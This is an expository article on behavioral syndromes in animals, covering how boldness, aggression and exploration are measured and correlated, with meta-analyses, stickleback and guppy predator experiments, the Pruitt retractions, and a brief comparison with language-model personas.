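# Behavioral syndromes in animals, and which trait clusters need biology or language

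## What a behavioral syndrome is and how it is measured

A behavioral syndrome is a correlation between different behaviors across the individuals of a population. In the 1970s the biologist Felicity Huntingford tested three-spined sticklebacks, which are small fish, exposing the same individuals to a predator in some tests and a rival in others. The fish most aggressive toward other sticklebacks were also relatively bold near the predator and tended to be hostile toward fish of other species. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, count this work among the first demonstrations of a syndrome. Biologists have since reported similar links in spiders, birds, rodents and many other animals, none of which has language.

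Such links are a puzzle for behavioral ecology, the study of how behavior serves survival and reproduction, because behavior that carries over from one setting to another can harm the animal. An animal with full control over its behavior would be fierce with rivals and careful with predators, and its behavior in one setting would not predict its behavior in the other. *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004), a review that shaped much of the field's vocabulary, describes a fishing spider in which some females apparently attack every male they meet and so never mate. One proposed explanation is that voracious feeding benefits hungry juveniles, but adult females cannot suppress it toward potential mates.

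A syndrome belongs to a population, and each individual in that population has a behavioral type, such as "more aggressive" or "less aggressive". Individuals can change their behavior between situations and still keep their type, because the syndrome lies in their rank order. All the fish in a tank may become more cautious when a predator appears, but the boldest fish beforehand are still among the boldest afterwards. Sih and colleagues defined the term broadly enough to cover a single behavior in two situations. In their salamander example, the larvae that are most active in clean water are also the most active in water that carries cues of predatory sunfish, even though activity near sunfish gets larvae eaten. Many later authors reserve the term for links between behaviors with different functions, such as fighting and exploring.

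### Trait names and the tests behind them

The usual names for the traits come from Réale and colleagues, who sorted them into five categories. Boldness is an animal's reaction to a situation that is risky but not new. Exploration is its reaction to a new place, object or food. Activity is its general level of movement, which observers measure best where nothing is new or dangerous. Aggressiveness covers an animal's hostile reactions to members of its own species, and sociability covers its other reactions to their presence or absence. Boldness and exploration are hard to separate in practice, because a new object might be a predator.

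Fifteen years later, Laskowski, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, complained that researchers had come to treat these categories as the established structure of animal behavior, although Réale's group had offered them as a working tool. They argue that in most cases nobody knows whether two measures, such as the time an animal takes to leave a refuge and the distance it travels in an open arena, express one trait or two. They advise naming each behavior by what the observer recorded. This matters for syndromes because if two tests measure the same trait under different names, a correlation between them shows only that the tests agree.

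Much of the data comes from a few tests. In the open-field test, an experimenter places the animal in a bare, unfamiliar arena and records how far it travels or, with a rodent, how often it rears up. Researchers usually interpret a high score as exploration. But the animal did not choose to enter the arena, and it may be moving because it is afraid or because it is generally active.

The novel-object test measures how long an animal takes to approach something it has never seen, often with food nearby. Réale's group recommend running it in the home cage, so that the object is the only new thing. The choice of object matters. Eastern chipmunks ignored a small ball, and some pushed it aside to reach the seeds underneath. They hesitated when the object was a pair of wool socks, some for much longer than others.

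In an emergence test, the animal starts in a shelter and the observer times how long it takes to come out, sometimes after a simulated attack. Quick emergence usually counts as boldness. To measure aggression, experimenters stage an intrusion with a rival or a mirror and time how long the animal takes to attack.

Field researchers adapt these tests to what a wild animal is already doing. Garamszegi, Markó and colleagues (2015), in *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations*, studied male collared flycatchers, small songbirds that court females at nest-boxes in the hills near Budapest. They put a caged female on the box and timed how long the male took to land at the entrance. Then they attached a sheet of paper with colored drawings to the front and timed him again, using the extra delay as his score for avoiding novelty. To score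 aggression, they next presented a caged male and timed how long the resident took to touch the cage, with a limit of five minutes. Finally, to measure risk-taking, an observer walked toward the bird and noted how close a human could come before he fled for good.

### Repeatability

A single test on a single day cannot separate a bold fish from a fish having a bold day. For that, researchers test each animal more than once and calculate repeatability, the share of the variation in a behavior that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

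R = s_A² / (s_A² + s²)

Here s_A² is the variance among individuals and s² is the variance within individuals over time. A repeatability of 1 would mean that each animal scored the same every time, so all the variation was among animals. At 0, knowing which animal was tested would not help predict its score.

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, pooled 759 published estimates from 114 studies of 98 species and found a mean repeatability of 0.37. So a little over a third of the variation in a typical behavior comes from lasting differences between individuals. Laskowski and colleagues stress that the rest has other sources, including changing surroundings and measurement error. Aggression was among the most repeatable behaviors and activity among the least. The average is only a rough guide to boldness or exploration, since well over half the estimates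 concerned courtship and mate choice, and only two studies dealt with exploration.

Repeated testing is difficult because an arena is novel only on the first visit. Great tits explored a test room faster on their second visit, especially when it came soon after the first. Experimenters can use a different object each time, but an animal may get used to novelty itself.

### Two kinds of correlation

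Repeated tests also let researchers distinguish two kinds of correlation between behaviors. The among-individual correlation is the correlation between individuals' average levels of the two behaviors. It is positive, for example, if animals that are more aggressive on average are also more exploratory on average. The within-individual correlation measures how much the two behaviors rise and fall together in the same animal from one occasion to the next.

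Only an among-individual correlation is evidence of a syndrome, but an observer can easily confuse it with a within-individual one. Garamszegi and colleagues describe animals that fight and explore little in the cold and do more of both when it is warm. If an observer tests each animal once, some on cold days and some on warm ones, aggression and exploration will correlate across the sample even if no animal is lastingly more aggressive or more exploratory than any other.

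The confusion occurs in real data. *Early-life diet composition affects phenotypic variation of correlated animal personality traits* reports that fledgling birds with a faster breath rate were also more docile when handled. Repeated measurements let the researchers separate differences between birds from changes within each bird, and they found the link within individuals, with a bird becoming more docile when its breath rate rose from one sampling to the next.

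A formula connects the levels. Niels Dingemanse and colleagues set it out for behavioral syndromes in 2012, and geneticists had used the same kind of decomposition since the 1960s:

r_P = r_ind√(R₁R₂) + r_e√((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

A researcher who measures each behavior once per animal gets the raw, or "phenotypic", correlation, r_P. It combines the among-individual correlation, r_ind, and the within-individual correlation, r_e, each weighted according to the share of the variation found at its level. These shares depend on the repeatabilities of the two behaviors, R₁ and R₂.

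Suppose two behaviors each have the average repeatability of 0.37, with an among-individual correlation of 0.5 and no within-individual correlation. The first term is then 0.5 × √(0.37 × 0.37) = 0.185 and the second is zero, so the correlation in the raw data is about 0.19. Even a perfect syndrome, with r_ind = 1, would produce a raw correlation of only 0.37.

Low repeatability is one problem, and a within-individual correlation is another. The last two of the table's five cases come from *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components* (Garamszegi and Herczeg, 2012), and the other three follow from the formula.

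| Repeatability of both behaviors | Among-individual correlation | Within-individual correlation | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.37 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.37 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

A raw correlation of 0.19 is thus consistent with either a fairly strong syndrome or none, and a syndrome could exist even if the raw correlation is zero.

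Averaging several tests per animal reduces the first problem. With four tests of each behavior, the correlation of 0.19 in the worked example would rise to about 0.35. Researchers can also apply a statistical correction for low repeatability, which *Estimating Phenotypic Correlations* traces to an equation the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The more general remedy is a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates variation at the two levels separately.

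Garamszegi and Herczeg doubt that this works well in practice. An animal cannot fight a rival and explore a new place at the same moment, so the two measurements always come from different times. If the tests follow closely, the first may upset the animal and alter its behavior in the second. If the experimenter waits, the animal's hunger or mood may change. They also simulated studies of various sizes, starting with 30 animals tested three times each, and concluded that realistic samples are too small to separate the two correlations efficiently.

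Raw correlations seem to mislead less than the worked example suggests. In *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, Brommer and Class (2017) collected 109 pairs of estimates from 30 studies of 22 species. Contrary to their expectation, the raw correlation was on average a reasonable predictor of the among-individual correlation in both size and sign. By the formula, two equally repeatable behaviors give a raw correlation as large as the among-individual one only if the within-individual correlation is about as large too, so the within-individual correlation of zero in the worked example may be unusual in practice. Brommer and Class still warn against relying on the raw correlation in any particular study.

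### What could cause the correlation

An among-individual correlation does not show which of several possible causes produced it, some of which are genetic. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both behaviors, for instance through a hormone that acts on many tissues. In linkage disequilibrium, different genes affect the two behaviors, but certain variants of those genes occur together more often than expected by chance. Correlational selection, which favors certain combinations of traits, can keep those variants together.

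Individuals with the same genes may also differ in state, meaning a lasting feature such as size, energy reserves or expected future offspring that affects which behavior benefits the animal most. Han and Dingemanse (2015), in *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*, predict that animals short of protein will be both bolder and more aggressive than well-fed ones, because they have less future reproduction to lose. Early surroundings can act more directly. If food or danger in early life alters the development of several behaviors, animals from the same kind of place will resemble each other in all of them. Learning can also link behaviors, as when a young animal copies both its caution and its behavior toward rivals from the same parent.

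Huntingford's stickleback results may also include an artifact of measurement. Réale and colleagues point out that if every test takes place in an unfamiliar aquarium, the correlation between inspecting predators, attacking rivals and exploring may reflect only how much each fish fears an unfamiliar aquarium. The experimenter has to change the setting to remove this artifact. Repeating the tests would not be enough, because fear of the tank is a lasting difference between fish and therefore contributes to the among-individual correlation.

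The choice of animals can also bias the result. Garamszegi's group tested 337 flycatchers but failed to catch and identify 95 of them afterward, and shyer birds were harder to catch. A study limited to trapped birds would have missed part of the range of behavior.

### Constraint or adaptation

Biologists also disagree about why such correlations persist. The constraint hypothesis holds that behaviors correlate because they share mechanisms that are hard to separate, so selection for one changes the other too. The adaptive hypothesis holds that they correlate because selection favored the combination where it improved fitness.

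The fishing spider's behavior seems to support the constraint view, since it is hard to see what a female gains by attacking every male. Supporters of the adaptive view reply, as Sih and colleagues explain, that genetic correlations can themselves evolve. If a pleiotropic gene links two behaviors that would work better separately, selection should favor variants of other genes that weaken the link. Breeding experiments on small parts of the fruit-fly wing suggest that even tightly integrated proportions can change independently. Behavior that looks like a mistake in one test may also benefit an animal over its lifetime. Prey that cannot tell whether a predator is around may do best to stay near shelter all the time, even though they miss meals on safe days.

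The constraint and adaptive hypotheses predict different patterns across populations. Under the constraint hypothesis, boldness and aggression should correlate in every population of a species if they correlate in one, and populations that are bolder on average should also be more aggressive on average. Under the adaptive hypothesis, the correlation can be strong in one environment and absent in another. Finding a gene or hormone that affects both traits would not be enough to decide between the hypotheses, because selection may have shaped that shared influence.

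### Why ask this of language models

Language models have no genes or hormones, but some of their traits are also correlated. Their training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, most of it written by humans. In fine-tuning, further training adjusts the model's behavior, for example so that it answers questions helpfully. A persona is a character, with a typical set of traits, that a model can express.

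Pleiotropy and energy reserves cannot link a language model's traits, but measurement artifacts can. A questionnaire's wording may affect many answers at once, much as an unfamiliar tank may affect every test of a fish. Learning from others could also link the traits, and a model does this on a far larger scale than a stickleback can. People whose own traits correlate wrote much of the text it learns from, and that text includes many characters who are both reckless and quarrelsome, or both timid and mild.

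## How strongly boldness, aggression and exploration go together

On average, these behaviors correlate only weakly. *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2012) combined 105 independent estimates of the correlation between two of four behaviors: activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking (the paper's term for boldness). The estimates came from more than 50 vertebrate species, and most were raw correlations. The mean correlation was 0.264.

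The true figure is probably lower, because researchers publish clear correlations more readily than null results. The collection had fewer small studies with null or negative results than chance would produce. The team corrected for this with the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many results are missing and adds them back. This added 15 results and lowered the mean to 0.198, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.138 to 0.257.

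A correlation of 0.198 does little to help predict what one animal will do. Suppose a biologist splits a population into a bolder half and a shyer half. With no correlation, 50% of the bolder animals would also be in the more aggressive half. With a correlation of 0.198, and scores that follow a bell curve, about 56% would.

The underlying syndrome may be stronger than the raw correlation of 0.198 suggests. Garamszegi and colleagues had repeatability figures for 41 cases, which averaged 0.48. If there is no within-individual correlation, the formula in the previous section turns 0.198 into an among-individual correlation of about 0.42, and the 56% becomes 64%. If the within-individual correlation is about as strong as the among-individual one, 0.198 needs no adjustment. The team also found stronger correlations where the behaviors were more repeatable, as they would expect if the among-individual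 correlation is usually larger than the within-individual one. The true value is therefore probably somewhat above 0.198.

Correlations were also stronger when researchers tested both behaviors in the same place, although the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.044). This is consistent with the concern that fear of an unfamiliar tank can affect every test done in it. The time between tests made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against passing moods as the main explanation.

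Of the 250 correlations in the raw data, 195 were positive. This surprised the researchers, because selection could just as well favor animals that are bold but peaceful. They suggest that a general temperament may underlie several behaviors. Fear of the test setting would also produce mostly positive correlations.

The results varied widely between studies. Eleven estimates for great tits ran from −0.22 to 0.57, and those for sticklebacks varied about as much. Chance explains part of this. With 45 animals and a true correlation of 0.2, a study could easily report anything from −0.10 to 0.47. But the team's figures imply that sampling error accounts for only about a third of the variation between studies. Evolutionary relatedness does not seem to explain the rest, since correlations were no more similar in closely related species than in distant ones. Fish and reptiles showed stronger correlations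 on average than birds and mammals. However, most species were represented by a single population, so apparent differences between species could be differences between populations or laboratories.

### How many animals a study needs

A correlation of 0.2 is hard to detect. The usual calculation starts by converting the correlation r into a quantity called Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

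The conversion is useful because the standard error of z depends almost entirely on the number of animals, n, and is about 1/√(n − 3). A researcher who wants an 80% chance of a significant result, at the usual 5% level, needs z to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away from zero. Solving for n gives:

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

For r = 0.2, z is 0.203 and the required sample is 194 animals. For the corrected mean correlation of 0.198, it is 198 animals, the figure Garamszegi and colleagues report. The average sample in their collection was 45, and all but one of the publications had samples smaller than 198.

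With 45 animals, a study has about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. The observed correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant, so every such study that detects it overstates the true value by nearly half or more. Of the 105 estimates, 40 were significant, but 26 of the others were larger than 0.198. A study of 40 animals that finds no syndrome is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

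### Which behaviors go together

The overall average hides large differences between pairs of behaviors. *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviors with implications for behavioral syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2013), a companion paper with almost the same title, compared the pairs using data from 81 papers. Activity correlated at 0.345 with exploration of a new environment, but at only 0.074 with exploration of a new object.

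They also calculated partial correlations, which measure the link between two behaviors after removing the influence of the others. Two links did not depend on the other behaviors: animals that explored new places were more active, and animals that explored new objects took more risks. The link between aggression and exploring new places consistently weakened, so it may exist partly because both are linked to a third behavior. Differences in repeatability are unlikely to explain the pattern, because average repeatability was similar for all the behaviors.

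More recent studies look more closely at the same pairs of traits by testing each animal several times. Martorell-Barceló, Signaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Chronotypes-personality behavioural syndromes in wild marine fish*, caught pearly razorfish off Mallorca. These small fish bury themselves in sand to rest and escape predators. The team kept each fish alone in a tank and ran four tests a day for four days. They put a toy in the tank to measure exploration, filmed undisturbed swimming to measure activity, and counted attacks on a mirror to measure aggression. To measure boldness, they chased the fish with tweezers for five seconds and timed how long the fish took to come out of the sand. Sanllehi, Signaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Disparate behavioral types in wild and reared juveniles of gilthead seabream*, used similar tests on 31 wild and 37 farmed fish, and added a test of sociability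 with another fish behind glass.

In *Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats*, Schabacker, Castiglione and colleagues (2025) released wild male nectar-feeding bats one at a time into a flight cage in Costa Rica. On different nights the cage was empty, held a strange object, or held a feeder under a bright light, which bats treat as a danger. In *Integrating behavioural thermoregulatory strategy into the animal personality framework*, Horváth, Sos and colleagues (2024) filmed 36 male common lizards from Romania. They recorded how much each lizard moved, how long it hid, and how soon it came out to bask after an experimenter grabbed it and put it under its shelter.

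The table shows the among-individual correlations. Where a number is positive, animals that took more risks, moved more or approached objects more readily on one test also did so on the other.

| Animal | Number of animals | New object and risk | Movement and risk | New object and movement | Aggression with the other behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearly razorfish | about 40 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.65 | no clear link |
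| Gilthead seabream | 68 | 0.58 (unclear) | 0.06 (unclear) | 0.65 | no clear link |
| Nectar-feeding bat | 43 | 0.67 | 0.24 (unclear) | 0.47 | not tested |
| Common lizard | 36 | not tested | 0.59 | not tested | not tested |

Several of these correlations are far above 0.2, partly because they exclude temporary changes within animals. The razorfish's response to the toy had a repeatability of 0.16, against 0.67 for boldness. If there were no within-individual correlation, the near-perfect correlation of 0.94 would appear in raw data as about 0.31. In the seabream, the correlation of 0.65 between exploration and activity corresponded to a raw correlation of 0.42. The bat figures still include some temporary variation, because the researchers reduced it only by averaging two trials of each test.

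Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. For razorfish, the interval for the correlation between activity and boldness ran from 0.12 to 0.97. For seabream, the correlation between exploration and boldness was 0.58, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.93, so the data are consistent with a strong positive correlation, no correlation or a negative one.

A more serious problem is that the scores overlap. In the razorfish, time spent out of the sand contributed to both the exploration and activity scores, while boldness was measured by how long a fish took to leave the sand. The least exploratory fish spent no time near the toy and was also the shyest, taking almost eight hours on average to emerge after the simulated attack. A buried fish cannot inspect a toy, so reluctance to leave the sand could produce all three correlations by itself. The seabream scores for exploration, activity and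 sociability also shared a measure of time outside the refuge, and exploration correlated clearly only with activity and sociability. In the bats, all three scores depended heavily on the number of landings, the share of the cage visited and the time in flight.

The lizard researchers reduced the overlap by counting movements per minute spent outside the shelter, so a lizard that hid for most of the hour could still get a high activity score. Activity and risk-taking still correlated at 0.59, and none of the within-individual correlations between activity, hiding and risk-taking differed clearly from zero. Of the four studies, this one provides the best evidence that active animals also take more risks.

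### Aggression often stands apart

These newer results offer little support for the field's classic example, the bold and aggressive stickleback. In the razorfish, attacks on a mirror did not clearly correlate with exploration, activity or boldness. But when Martorell-Barceló and colleagues fitted the fish with transmitters after the tests and returned them to the sea, the more aggressive ones started and ended their day later.

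In the seabream, the correlations between aggression and the other four behaviors ranged from −0.08 to 0.26, and none was distinguishable from zero. Farmed fish were on average both more aggressive and more active than wild ones. But once Sanllehi and colleagues accounted for a fish's origin, more aggressive individuals did not tend to be more active. Two groups can therefore differ in two behaviors even if no syndrome links those behaviors among individuals.

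Neither the bat study nor the lizard study tested aggression. Horváth and colleagues cite an earlier study of common lizards that did, which found no correlation between aggression, activity, risk-taking and sociability. Two other studies of the species found that risk-taking correlated with activity or with sociability. Horváth's team thinks these differences suggest that syndromes in common lizards depend on local conditions, but notes that the earlier studies used raw correlations.

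These results are compatible with a modest link between aggression and boldness. In the seabream, the interval for that pair ran from −0.57 to 0.62, which easily includes the average from the 2012 meta-analysis. But the results make it unlikely that aggression is as closely tied to boldness in every species as activity is to boldness in the lizards.

### Correlations that appear and disappear with age

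In *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, Wuerz and Krüger (2015) followed 52 captive birds for almost a year. They tested each bird twice at each of three ages: about two months, between three and four months (when zebra finches begin to breed), and about a year. They measured aggression by the number of attacks on a mirror, activity by movement in the home cage, and boldness by willingness to approach a new object.

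At two months, the finches' aggression did not correlate with their activity or their willingness to approach the object. In the young adults, the more aggressive birds were more active (correlation 0.49) and less willing to approach the object (−0.57). The more active birds were also less willing to approach it (−0.56). By the age of one year, all three correlations had disappeared, so whether a study of these finches would have found a syndrome depends on the age at which it tested them.

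The young adults' pattern is also the reverse of the usual one, since the aggressive birds were shy. It came almost entirely from the females. Wuerz and Krüger suggest that young females become more active and more hostile to competitors while choosing a mate.

This was probably not a syndrome in the strict sense, though. At that age, the repeatability was 0.16 for boldness and 0.29 for aggression, and neither was clearly above zero. With such low values, even a perfect among-individual correlation would produce a raw correlation of only about 0.22 in single tests, or 0.35 in averages of two tests. The observed correlation was considerably stronger, so much of it probably came from temporary changes within birds. Test order may have contributed to the link between activity and boldness, because the new object went into the cage directly after the activity test, so a bird that was agitated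 that morning would have been agitated in both. Still, the repeatability estimates are imprecise, so a real but short-lived syndrome remains possible.

### One trait or two

Researchers also use trait names inconsistently. Approaching a new object counted as boldness in the finch study but as exploration in the razorfish, seabream and bat studies. Moving around an unfamiliar cage counted as exploration in the finch study, but the bat researchers called it "proactiveness," meaning an active response to stress.

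Laskowski and colleagues warn that such naming invites "jingle-jangle" fallacies. Researchers commit the jingle fallacy when they assume that two tests measure the same trait because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when they assume that two tests measure different traits because the names differ. The 2013 meta-analysis suggests that "exploration" is a case of the jingle fallacy. If exploring a new place and exploring a new object expressed a single trait, they should correlate about equally with activity, but one correlation was more than four times the other. The jangle fallacy is likely where "exploration" and "activity" both depend on how long a fish stays out of its refuge.

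As a control, Schabacker and colleagues repeated their object test with an object that the bats already knew, and the bats inspected it less often than the strange one. They repeated the feeding test with the light off, and the bats fed more. These controls show that novelty and danger affected the bats' average behavior, but not why some bats scored higher than others. A bat that flies more will come across both the object and the feeder more often, whether or not it is curious or brave. To separate two traits, an experimenter needs at least two different tests of each. If tests of the same supposed trait correlate no better with each other than with tests of the other trait, there is little reason to treat the traits as distinct.

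Even a precise correlation between two well-defined traits would not show what causes it. A weak raw correlation can occur alongside a strong genetic correlation if each behavior is only weakly heritable. It may also be unclear which trait influences the other. The lizards that took more risks also chose higher body temperatures, with a correlation of 0.34. A warm lizard runs faster, so it can take risks more safely, but a lizard that takes risks can also use the exposed spots where basking is best. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes either the lizards' temperature or the danger they face, rather than longer observation.

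### Retracted studies

Some of the field's published evidence was fabricated. Jonathan Pruitt, a behavioral ecologist at McMaster University in Canada, was a prominent researcher on personality in social spiders. According to Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023), Pruitt typically shared data he claimed to have collected in the field with collaborators, who trusted that it was real. One of them was Kate Laskowski, who led the review on naming. After learning of anomalies in the data, she helped start public scrutiny of Pruitt's work in 2020. By May 2023, journals had retracted 15 of Pruitt's papers and attached corrections or expressions of concern to six more. Retractions have since risen to 19.

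McMaster University's *Research Integrity* summary reports fabrication and falsification in connection with eight papers. In two papers from 2013, the investigators found the same boldness scores repeated more often than chance or biology could explain. In another case, values from a study of one species reappeared unchanged in a later paper on a different species. The investigators also concluded that additional experiments reported in *Nature* in 2014 never took place.

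The average correlations in the 2012 meta-analysis do not depend on this work, because that analysis covered only vertebrates. The retractions mainly affect claims about spiders, such as the claim that the personalities of a colony's average and most extreme members predict how the colony behaves. Pruitt's doctoral dissertation, which dealt directly with correlated behaviors in a social spider, has also been withdrawn. The retractions most weaken the idea that repeated contact with the same companions makes individuals differ more consistently from one another, since three of the eight papers dealt with the effects of such contact in spiders.

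## How predators and other surroundings change the correlation

The constraint hypothesis predicts that a correlation found in one population of a species will appear in every other population. Three-spined sticklebacks are well suited to testing this because they live in many lakes, ponds and rivers, often with little movement between them, and only some of these waters contain larger fish that eat sticklebacks.

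### Sticklebacks with and without predators

Huntingford's experiments, published in 1976, showed that bolder sticklebacks can also be more aggressive, but not that this is true everywhere. Alison Bell and Judy Stamps investigated this in 2004 by following young fish from two populations as they grew up. In another comparison of two populations, published in 2005, Bell found that boldness and aggression correlated in the population that lived with many predators but not in the one that lived with few.

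This result counts against the strictest form of the constraint hypothesis. In the doctoral thesis *Cognition in freshwater fish*, Brydges (2007) accepted it as support for the adaptive hypothesis but pointed out that comparing two populations cannot show which feature of the surroundings matters. Two streams that differ in predators may also differ in temperature, food or crowding.

A correlation can also be significant in one population but not in another just by chance. If a biologist tests 40 fish from each of two populations and finds correlations of 0.35 and 0.25, only the first is significant, because the threshold for 40 fish is about 0.31. But the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two Fisher's z values is √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)). To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a population with a true correlation of 0.4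 from one with no correlation, the biologist needs about 90 fish from each.

Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reduced both problems in 2007 by comparing 12 populations and treating each as a single data point. They tested young sticklebacks for aggression, activity and several kinds of exploration. The more aggressive sticklebacks were also more active and exploratory in ponds with predatory fish, but these behaviors correlated weakly or not at all in ponds without them. Chance events in each pond's history are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. However, the ponds with predators were also larger, so pond size could also explain the pattern.

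In work from the thesis, published in 2008, Brydges and colleagues found a different pattern. They sampled four pond and four river populations that faced different numbers of predators, and the behaviors correlated in only one, a river population with heavy predation. The effect of predators on average boldness also depended on the habitat. In rivers, fish that lived with more predators were shyer, but the boldest pond fish came from a pond with heavy predation.

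*Structural consistency of behavioural syndromes* (2012) describes sticklebacks as having syndromes where predation is significant and none where it is reduced or absent. That summary fits the populations Bell and Dingemanse studied, but not most of Brydges's. Some of Brydges's populations may have had a modest syndrome that the tests did not detect, but so may the predator-free ponds in the 2007 study.

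Results from nine-spined sticklebacks, a related species, also fit the constraint hypothesis poorly, but for a different reason. Researchers raised fish from two marine and two pond populations individually, without contact with predators or other sticklebacks. The pond fish, whose ancestors had lived without predatory fish, were bolder and more aggressive than the marine fish. The hypothesis predicts this difference between populations, but the researchers found little evidence that the two traits were correlated among individuals. Selection in the ponds may have favored both traits without any shared mechanism.

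### A correlation that appeared after predation

In 2007 Alison Bell and Andrew Sih reported a correlation that formed within a single generation. They measured boldness and aggression in individually marked sticklebacks, exposed the fish to trout that could catch and eat them, and then measured the survivors again. The two behaviors were correlated only after the exposure, when bolder survivors were also more aggressive.

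This could have happened because the trout ate more fish with certain combinations of traits, or because the survivors changed their behavior. Selective predation can create a correlation even if no fish changes its behavior. Suppose 100 fish are divided equally among four types: bold and aggressive, bold and peaceful, shy and aggressive, and shy and peaceful. The correlation between boldness and aggression is zero. If trout eat 16 of the 25 bold, peaceful fish and 16 of the 25 shy, aggressive fish, but 9 of each other type, the correlation among the 50 survivors is 0.28.

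Bell and Sih could separate the two processes because they had scored every fish before the trout arrived. If deaths had strengthened the correlation, the survivors' earlier scores would already correlate more strongly than those of the whole starting group. If behavioral change had strengthened it, the survivors' later scores would correlate more strongly than their earlier ones. Bell and Sih concluded that both had contributed.

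The deaths best support the adaptive hypothesis because they show correlational selection in progress. This selection would change the next generation only if the fish inherited their combinations of traits. The behavioral change doesn't require inherited differences, so it also suggests another way to interpret the comparisons between populations. If meeting predators can link boldness to aggression within a lifetime, fish caught in a dangerous pond might show the link even if they don't differ genetically from fish in a safe one. The link could also be temporary, because fish that have just escaped a trout may differ for a while in how frightened they are, and fear could suppress both risk-taking and fighting.

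To separate the effects of ancestry and experience, Dingemanse, Van Der Plas and colleagues (2009), in *Individual experience and evolutionary history of predation affect expression of heritable variation*, raised stickleback families from one population that had lived with predatory fish and one that had not. They also varied the young fish's own experience of predators. Both ancestry and experience affected how much inherited variation the fish showed.

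In *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues tested more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage. They recorded how each fish first explored a new place and how its exploration changed over the next few hours. The genetic correlation between the starting level and the later change differed between populations. This difference is stronger evidence against a fixed constraint than a difference in raw correlations would be, because it concerns the inherited part of the behavior. But both traits are aspects of exploration, and a link between boldness and aggression might be harder to change.

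### Adding predators to experimental ponds

In the wild, places with different predators usually differ in other ways too, often in food and water conditions. By eating prey, predators also leave more food for the survivors, which may then have less reason to take risks. Two research groups therefore added predators to some ponds and kept others free of them.

*An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour* (Miller, Samuk and Rennison, 2016) describes an experiment on hybrids of two kinds of stickleback from British Columbia. One kind lives near the lake bottom, while the other lives in open water, meets trout more often and has more armor. The researchers split each of five hybrid families between two large ponds and put trout in one. After the fish had bred for two generations, they tested 12 fish from each pond and measured their spines and bony plates.

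Fish with more armor around the pelvis swam higher in an unfamiliar tank (correlation 0.26), and fish with longer spines on their backs covered less distance (−0.26). Neither correlation was detectably stronger in the ponds with trout, but the study had little chance of detecting a difference. Miller and colleagues compared correlations across five pairs of ponds with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five pairs is 0.0625. Even if trout had strengthened the correlation in every pair, the p-value would have been above the usual 5% threshold.

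The hybrids provide better evidence about constraint. In one family, the two kinds of stickleback had been interbreeding for about 30 generations, long enough to separate many genes that were together only because they came from the same ancestor. Armor and behavior were still correlated across the fish as a whole. Miller and colleagues infer that some of the same genes affect both, or that the genes for each lie close together.

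In a longer experiment, described in *Predation as a driver of behavioural variation and trait integration*, Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro set up six ponds of guppies and added jaguar guapotes, predatory fish that ambush prey near the bottom, to three of them. To keep crowding similar, they removed guppies every six months from the ponds without predators, where the total weight of fish had grown to nearly twice that in the others. After two and a half years, or up to ten overlapping generations, they took 40 males from each pond. They measured the males' activity and height in the water on 14 days, and their delay before feeding on up to 20 days.

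Mitchell and colleagues had predicted stronger correlations in the ponds with predators. Some correlations did differ, but not as predicted. In the safe ponds, the more active guppies swam higher and, in the early trials, started feeding sooner, which they interpret as a boldness syndrome. These correlations were weaker in the ponds with predators, but there the guppies that stayed near the surface were slower to feed. At the start of the trials, the correlation between height in the water and delay in feeding was 0.29 with predators and 0.04 without.

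The surface was probably a refuge from a predator that hunted near the bottom. Swimming high in the water may therefore be a measure of boldness in a safe pond but of caution in a dangerous one. The guppies also had less opportunity to evolve than "ten generations" suggests. The predators seemed to eat mainly young guppies, and adult females can store sperm for long periods, so these females probably kept producing offspring only a few generations removed from the founders.

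### Tadpoles in pools with dragonfly larvae

In *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior*, McPherson, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied poison frog tadpoles on a small river island in French Guiana. The tadpoles lived in 12 artificial pools, eight of which contained tadpole-eating dragonfly larvae. On each of four days, the team measured how far each tadpole swam in an unfamiliar dish and how long it took to leave the covered half of another dish. They tested 48 tadpoles from pools with predators and 169 from pools without.

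Exposed tadpoles swam less and, on the first day, emerged later. In the unexposed group, tadpoles that swam farther also emerged sooner. The among-individual correlation was −0.36 (interval −0.66 to −0.03), which is negative because bold tadpoles have short emergence times. In the exposed group it was −0.38 (interval −0.73 to 0.05). The two estimates are almost identical, and the second is less certain mainly because the group was smaller. They therefore don't show that only the unexposed tadpoles had a syndrome, which would be the reverse of the stickleback pattern. The interval for the difference between the correlations ran from −0.50 to 0.53, so the study cannot rule out a large effect of predators on the correlation in either direction.

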